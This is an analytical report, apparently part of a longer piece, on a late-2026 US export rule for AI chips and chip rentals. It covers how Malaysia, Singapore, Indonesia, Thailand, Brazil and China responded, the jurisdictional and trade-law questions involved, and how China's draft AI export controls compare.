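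The word "tolerate" also leaves a host government unsure what it has to do. Malaysia has no duty under international law to enforce an American licence requirement, and renting chips to a Chinese company may be legal there. If BIS treats a refusal to act as tolerance, Malaysia would have to police a foreign rule on its own territory to avoid penalties. If the word means only that governments should not protect smugglers or falsify records, Malaysia could comply by enforcing its own laws against fraud and false customs declarations.

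## How host countries and China answered, late 2026

The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In the first weeks, most of their governments chose not to protest, unlike European governments in 1982. Malaysia told its data-centre operators to comply, while Singapore and Indonesia turned to talks with Washington. China, whose companies were the main target, threatened countermeasures.

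The rule came during a scandal, which makes its effects harder to isolate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his ties to Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government denies this. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Nvidia reappointed Jensen Huang on 23 November, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

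### Malaysia tells operators to comply

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to explain how the licences worked and what the rule meant for operators that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he said operators who want American chips must obey American regulations. Malaysia planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements.

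Johari was telling companies to obey a foreign law without making it part of Malaysian law. Malaysia had few rules of its own on rentals. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) explains that companies need no licence to import AI chips and that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to take American AI chips out of Malaysia, but rented chips stay in the country.

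The government faced this gap when journalists asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 12 November Johari said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips, and by 18 November Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating the company.

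Malaysia was also considering a law that would require data-centre developers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they bring in. This would help the government count chips and notice missing ones, but it would not learn which Chinese company was renting them unless the law also required disclosure of customers.

In late November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise data centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to these companies, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). This advice was broader than the American restriction, which does not in itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting a building to a listed company.

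### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion US dollars of data-centre investment since 2021. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, so the restrictions threaten a large part of the business.

Banking executives told Teoh that lenders had held up about half of all financing deals for planned data centres, and that they expected delays of up to six months. The report appeared on 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, so the lenders were reacting to the scandal and to the controls they expected. One banker said that without new chips "you can't even offer any compute". Shares in YTL Power, whose group runs data centres in Johor, fell by an eighth that week as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed.

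Investment approvals may have slowed even earlier. Teoh gives a total of 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, gives 123.5 billion for the first nine months. If both figures count the same kinds of project, the third quarter brought

123.5 − 95.8 = 27.7 billion ringgit,

compared with an average of 47.9 billion in each of the first two quarters. A few very large projects can change a quarterly total, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to blame the rule for every later decline.

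A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager added that operators often reserve electricity early to fix the price, even if they may never use it. Some of the capacity that now seems lost was probably speculative from the start.

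Nvidia made the immediate disruption worse. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was not letting its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, ship server orders to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). The rule itself still allowed companies to export with a licence, and the destination alone did not trigger a licence requirement for buyers with an American parent company.

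### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Singapore responded within hours of the announcement. Two ministries said in a joint statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' laws, including export controls. The ministries were also exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with the US authorities (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

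In their statement, the ministries disapproved of breaking foreign laws but promised action only against people who break Singapore's. A company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer, with honest paperwork, may not have broken any Singaporean law. Singapore's home affairs ministry had also complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiries, despite repeated requests.

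CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on access arrangements. "Trusted access" could mean an exemption like the one for American companies, or advance approval of particular operators, as in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Either would help Singaporean companies without changing the position of their competitors in Malaysia.

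Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced on 27 November that the government would agree on a single national position, enforce its existing rules against misuse of data centres, and ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. She urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, though the second is much harder for an IaaS operator.

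Hafid also said most AI services used by the public, including recommendation systems, fall outside the rule. This is true of the control on renting to Chinese companies, but the separate licence requirement for Indonesia has no exception for recommendation systems. An Indonesian-owned online shop that wants new advanced chips for its own recommendations still needs a licence.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Kirida also promised closer scrutiny of data centres, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

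Brazil's government said less. *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported on 17 November that the government was assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip imports. By 3 December, Serpro, the state's information technology company, had finished testing Huawei AI equipment and was negotiating to install it in the federal government's systems (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*).

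Serpro had completed the tests within 17 days of the American announcement, so the project probably began earlier. That makes it a weak example of what American cloud companies have long warned about, that export controls would drive governments to Chinese suppliers. It does show that a government can find a Chinese alternative for at least some of its work, though a few government systems need far fewer chips than the data centres of Johor.

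### The host countries' sovereignty argument

Malaysia allows an operator in the country to rent computing power to a Chinese company. The United States can still decide whether the rental continues because it can threaten the operator's supply of chips, even though neither the operator nor the customer is based in the United States. Malaysians cannot vote for the officials who made the rule, and Malaysia had no formal role in writing it.

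The objection is even stronger when the customer is a Malaysian bank. No Chinese customer is involved, and the exemption for American-owned operators means that the United States is favouring its own companies in Malaysia's home market.

The Brazilian journalist Luiz Queiroz (2026) similarly points out, in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, that BIS called Brazil a diversion risk without naming a Brazilian company or giving specific evidence of diversion there. Brazil plans to spend about a billion reais to expand its public supercomputing, partly to rely less on foreign infrastructure. The government may need American permission to receive the chips, depending on which ones it chooses.

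The United States replies that nobody is entitled to American technology. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that only trusted partners would continue to have access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. On this view, supply has always come with conditions, and operators that object to them can buy other technology.

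For new shipments from the United States, the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction favour Washington, because Nvidia is an American company. Malaysia's authority over Johor does not include a right to receive them. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice did not regard an American trade embargo, which is a stricter measure than a licence requirement, as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

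The reply is much weaker for chips already in Malaysia, whose owners may never have accepted any American conditions. For those chips, the United States must rely on the protective or effects ground, which is reasonable if the customer is designing weapons but harder to justify if the customer is training a customer-service chatbot.

The exemption for American companies does not make the rule an unlawful claim of jurisdiction, since states often treat their own nationals differently. A trade complaint would be a better way to challenge it. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export restrictions other than duties or taxes, and require equal treatment of member countries. The United States would rely on the exception for essential security interests, and Malaysia could answer that the exemption looks commercial. A complaint would take years, but an operator may need new chips within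 months.

Johari's words support this division. He told operators who want to acquire American chips to obey American regulations, which treats obedience as a condition of purchase without conceding that the United States may control every chip already in Malaysia. However, customary international law depends partly on what states tolerate, so if Malaysia does not object now to the claim over installed chips, it will have more trouble objecting later.

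### Why governments that could object complied

Operators have to choose between Chinese customers and new American chips. Giving up the customers may halve an operator's business, but without the chips it will eventually have no business left. Host governments face the same choice on a larger scale. China cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and a half-finished data centre is worth little without chips.

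Malaysia also has other business with the United States to protect. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa. China and Singapore each invested about 38 billion. BIS had threatened import restrictions against countries that "tolerate evasion", which could harm exporters unconnected to AI. Thailand was already preparing for higher American tariffs when it commented on the chip rule.

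Trade agreements are a less complete explanation. Malaysia signed one with Washington in October 2025 that included commitments on export controls. But in February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs Malaysia had been bargaining over. Johari's reported comments were about access to chips, not an obligation under the agreement.

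Some of the cooperation also reflects shared interests. Smugglers file false customs declarations and damage a country's reputation as a place to do business, so Malaysia and Singapore have their own reasons to stop them. Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary and found empty server racks, according to Ang. But these countries do not have the same interest in stopping ordinary rentals, which bring them investment and income. Officials often moved between smuggling and rentals in their statements, which made the agreement with Washington seem broader than it was.

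The European governments of 1982 were in a much stronger position than the Southeast Asian countries. Their companies already had the technology and could build the compressors without further American help, and President Reagan needed allied support for his policy towards the Soviet Union. The Southeast Asian countries depend on future deliveries and compete with one another for data centres, so a joint protest would have required each to give up the chance of better terms than its neighbours.

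### China's protest and its laws against foreign restrictions

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November, days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). It accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad (Sputnik, *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制*, 2026).

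The customer's nationality gives China a reason to protest, but no right to have a Malaysian company serve that customer. The complaint about interference in trade with third countries is stronger, and resembles the European complaint about the Siberian pipeline. But China has not consistently opposed such interference. In October 2025 it announced controls on some foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value, which resembled the American rules on foreign goods. China suspended these controls the following month during a trade truce.

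China also has laws that can penalise a company for obeying a foreign restriction. Suppose the Singaporean-owned operator in Johor has a sales office in Shanghai, and BIS refuses the licence it needs to keep renting a thousand H100s to its Chinese customer. If the operator doesn't stop the service by 17 February 2027, it risks losing its future chip supply. If it does stop, at least three Chinese measures could matter.

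The first is a set of blocking rules that the commerce ministry issued in January 2021. They cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country, and this rental fits that description well. The customer must report the problem within 30 days. If the ministry decides that the American rule is unjustified, it can issue an order forbidding compliance. A company can ask for an exemption from the order, but if it complies with the American rule without one, the customer can sue it for damages.

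Even without such an order, China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, forbids any organisation to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. The customer can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award compensation. Rules added in March 2025 let officials summon a company that helps carry out such measures and order it to change its conduct.

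The operator could argue that the American rule is not discriminatory because it applies to companies from every D:5 country. A Chinese court might reply that the rule selects customers by where their parent company is headquartered, and that BIS wrote it mainly with China in mind. The operator could also say that it ended the contract for commercial reasons, but a letter attributing the termination to the BIS deadline would be strong evidence against that claim.

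China's commerce ministry can also put a foreign company on its unreliable entity list if the company cuts off dealings with a Chinese company in breach of normal market principles and causes it serious harm. The ministry can then restrict the foreign company's trade with and investment in China, fine it, or bar its staff from entering the country.

How much these laws matter depends on what the operator has in China. Chinese authorities can act against the Shanghai office, its bank account and its staff. If the operator had no business in China, the customer would have to enforce a Chinese judgment in Singapore or Malaysia, which would be easier if the contract had given Chinese courts jurisdiction. The Malaysian government's support for compliance would not necessarily protect the operator in either place, because a minister's advice is not a law that overrides a contract.

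The operator's safest course would be to apply to BIS early and tell the customer about the application. It could also offer to reduce the rental to 757 H100s, which would stay below the American threshold and keep most of the service running. Beijing has reason to be lenient, because if it punished one Malaysian operator severely, others might refuse Chinese customers, leaving Chinese companies with even fewer chips to rent.

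### China's draft controls on AI

China had proposed its own export controls a month before the American rule. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Deploying a restricted model overseas would need permission, but using one through a website, an app or a programming interface would not.

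Under the draft, a Chinese developer that installs a restricted model on servers in Johor would be exporting it, but one that keeps the model in Hangzhou and lets a customer in Kuala Lumpur send it questions would not need a licence. BIS made nearly the same distinction in its 2014 opinion on online software, and Lutnick's order to Anthropic in June 2026 departed from that distinction for 18 days.

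China has good practical reasons for its approach. A developer that keeps the weights in China can earn money from foreign customers and still cut off a user, but it could not take back weights copied from a server in Johor. However, keeping the weights at home does not prevent distillation or criminal misuse of the service.

The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

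| Activity | China's draft of October 2026 | US rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer installs its own closed model in a foreign data centre | Licence if the model is restricted | Usually no licence, since BIS removed its classification for model weights |
| A foreign user reaches the model through an app or programming interface | Outside the draft | Usually no licence, despite the June order |
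| A developer publishes a new model's weights | Simplified licensing if the model is restricted | Mostly outside export controls |

China's draft is therefore stricter than the American rules on finished models. The United States focuses on chips, including those that a foreign operator already owns. China's control on deployment has a more ordinary basis, because it applies when a developer takes technology out of China and does not restrict which customers a Malaysian operator may serve.

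Both sets of controls could still apply to the same data centre. If a Chinese company wanted to serve Indonesian customers from Johor with a restricted closed model, it would need Chinese permission to install the model there. The data centre's operator would also need an American licence if the rental exceeded the threshold. The company could avoid both requirements by running the model in China and serving the customers over the internet, but it would then have to use chips that are in short supply there.
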